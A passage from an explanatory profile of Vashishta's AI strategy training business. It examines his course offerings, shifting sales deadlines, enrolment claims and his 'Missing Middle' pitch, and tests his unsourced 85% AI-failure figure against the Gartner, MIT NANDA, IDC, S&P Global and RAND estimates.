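The product management course best shows how he teaches. Its outline on High ROI Data Science lists mostly short videos and exercises about real companies. Students look for uses of AI at McDonald's and Ford, work out prices for Copilot and for Amazon's document reader Textract, and follow two experiments for Nike's SNKRS app. One exercise, about software for human resources departments, is labeled "Learn From My Mistakes". Several lessons cover resistance from colleagues, including one called "The Board Would Like A Word".

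Vashishta's sales deadlines may not be firm. In September 2025 he told subscribers that his self-paced Data & AI Strategist certification would go off sale after October 2. The Data & AI Technical Strategist Certification was on sale in July 2026. Either he kept selling the same course or he withdrew it and offered another with almost the same name.

His enrolment figures are also hard to interpret. HROI Certifications' *Courses & coaching to Accelerate Your Career* claimed more than 8,000 students in September 2025, with certificate holders in 47 countries. By spring 2026, his Stackforce profile listed more than 9,000 people since 2017. The growth is plausible, but he does not explain whether the total includes company workshops, free sessions or people who took several courses. The profile also attributes the whole total to instructor-led certification courses, although he dates the course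 business to 2019 and sells self-paced courses too.

HROI Certifications lists Airbus, Siemens, Walmart and JPMorgan Chase among the employers of its certificate holders, the same four companies Vashishta names most often as consulting clients. Consulting may have led to training there, but an employee can also buy a $195 course without the company hiring V Squared.

### The "Missing Middle"

Vashishta sells the courses with an argument he calls the "Missing Middle". On Stackforce he writes that large companies have enough engineers and executives but too few people between them who can turn an AI strategy into working projects and technology into value. He says this gap is where "over 85% of AI initiatives go to fail", and that he trains people to fill it.

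The gap itself is believable. An executive may ask for "an AI assistant for customers" without knowing what it would cost to run. The engineers may build it and learn later that most customers only wanted to track their parcels. Someone who understood both sides could have suggested a better tracking page. The product manager Vashishta wanted at strategy meetings in 2021 had much the same job.

The 85% figure is much weaker because he gives no source for it, although similar numbers have circulated for years. In 2018 Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. People often misquote this as a finding that 85% of AI projects fail. His figure may have originated with Gartner's prediction.

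Other estimates of AI failure rates vary widely. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, reported a 95% failure rate for generative AI pilots, from a report by MIT's NANDA initiative that looked for rapid revenue growth. 3Sixty Insights' *The Highs & Lows of AI Deployments* cites rates of about 88% from IDC, 42% from S&P Global and 80% from RAND, and warns that organizations define failure differently. A project that saves staff an hour a day but brings in no new customers could count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

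Even a reliable failure rate would not show why the projects failed. *Enterprise AI Strategy* uses the same 85%, but attributes it to companies overlooking routine work such as documentation, meetings and status updates. Vashishta had blamed high failure rates in 2025 on forcing AI into existing processes. He could answer that a person in the middle would have redesigned those processes, but some projects also fail because the data is poor, the model is not good enough or the customer does not want the product. To support his explanation, he would need to compare similar projects with and without such a person and show that those with one failed much less often.
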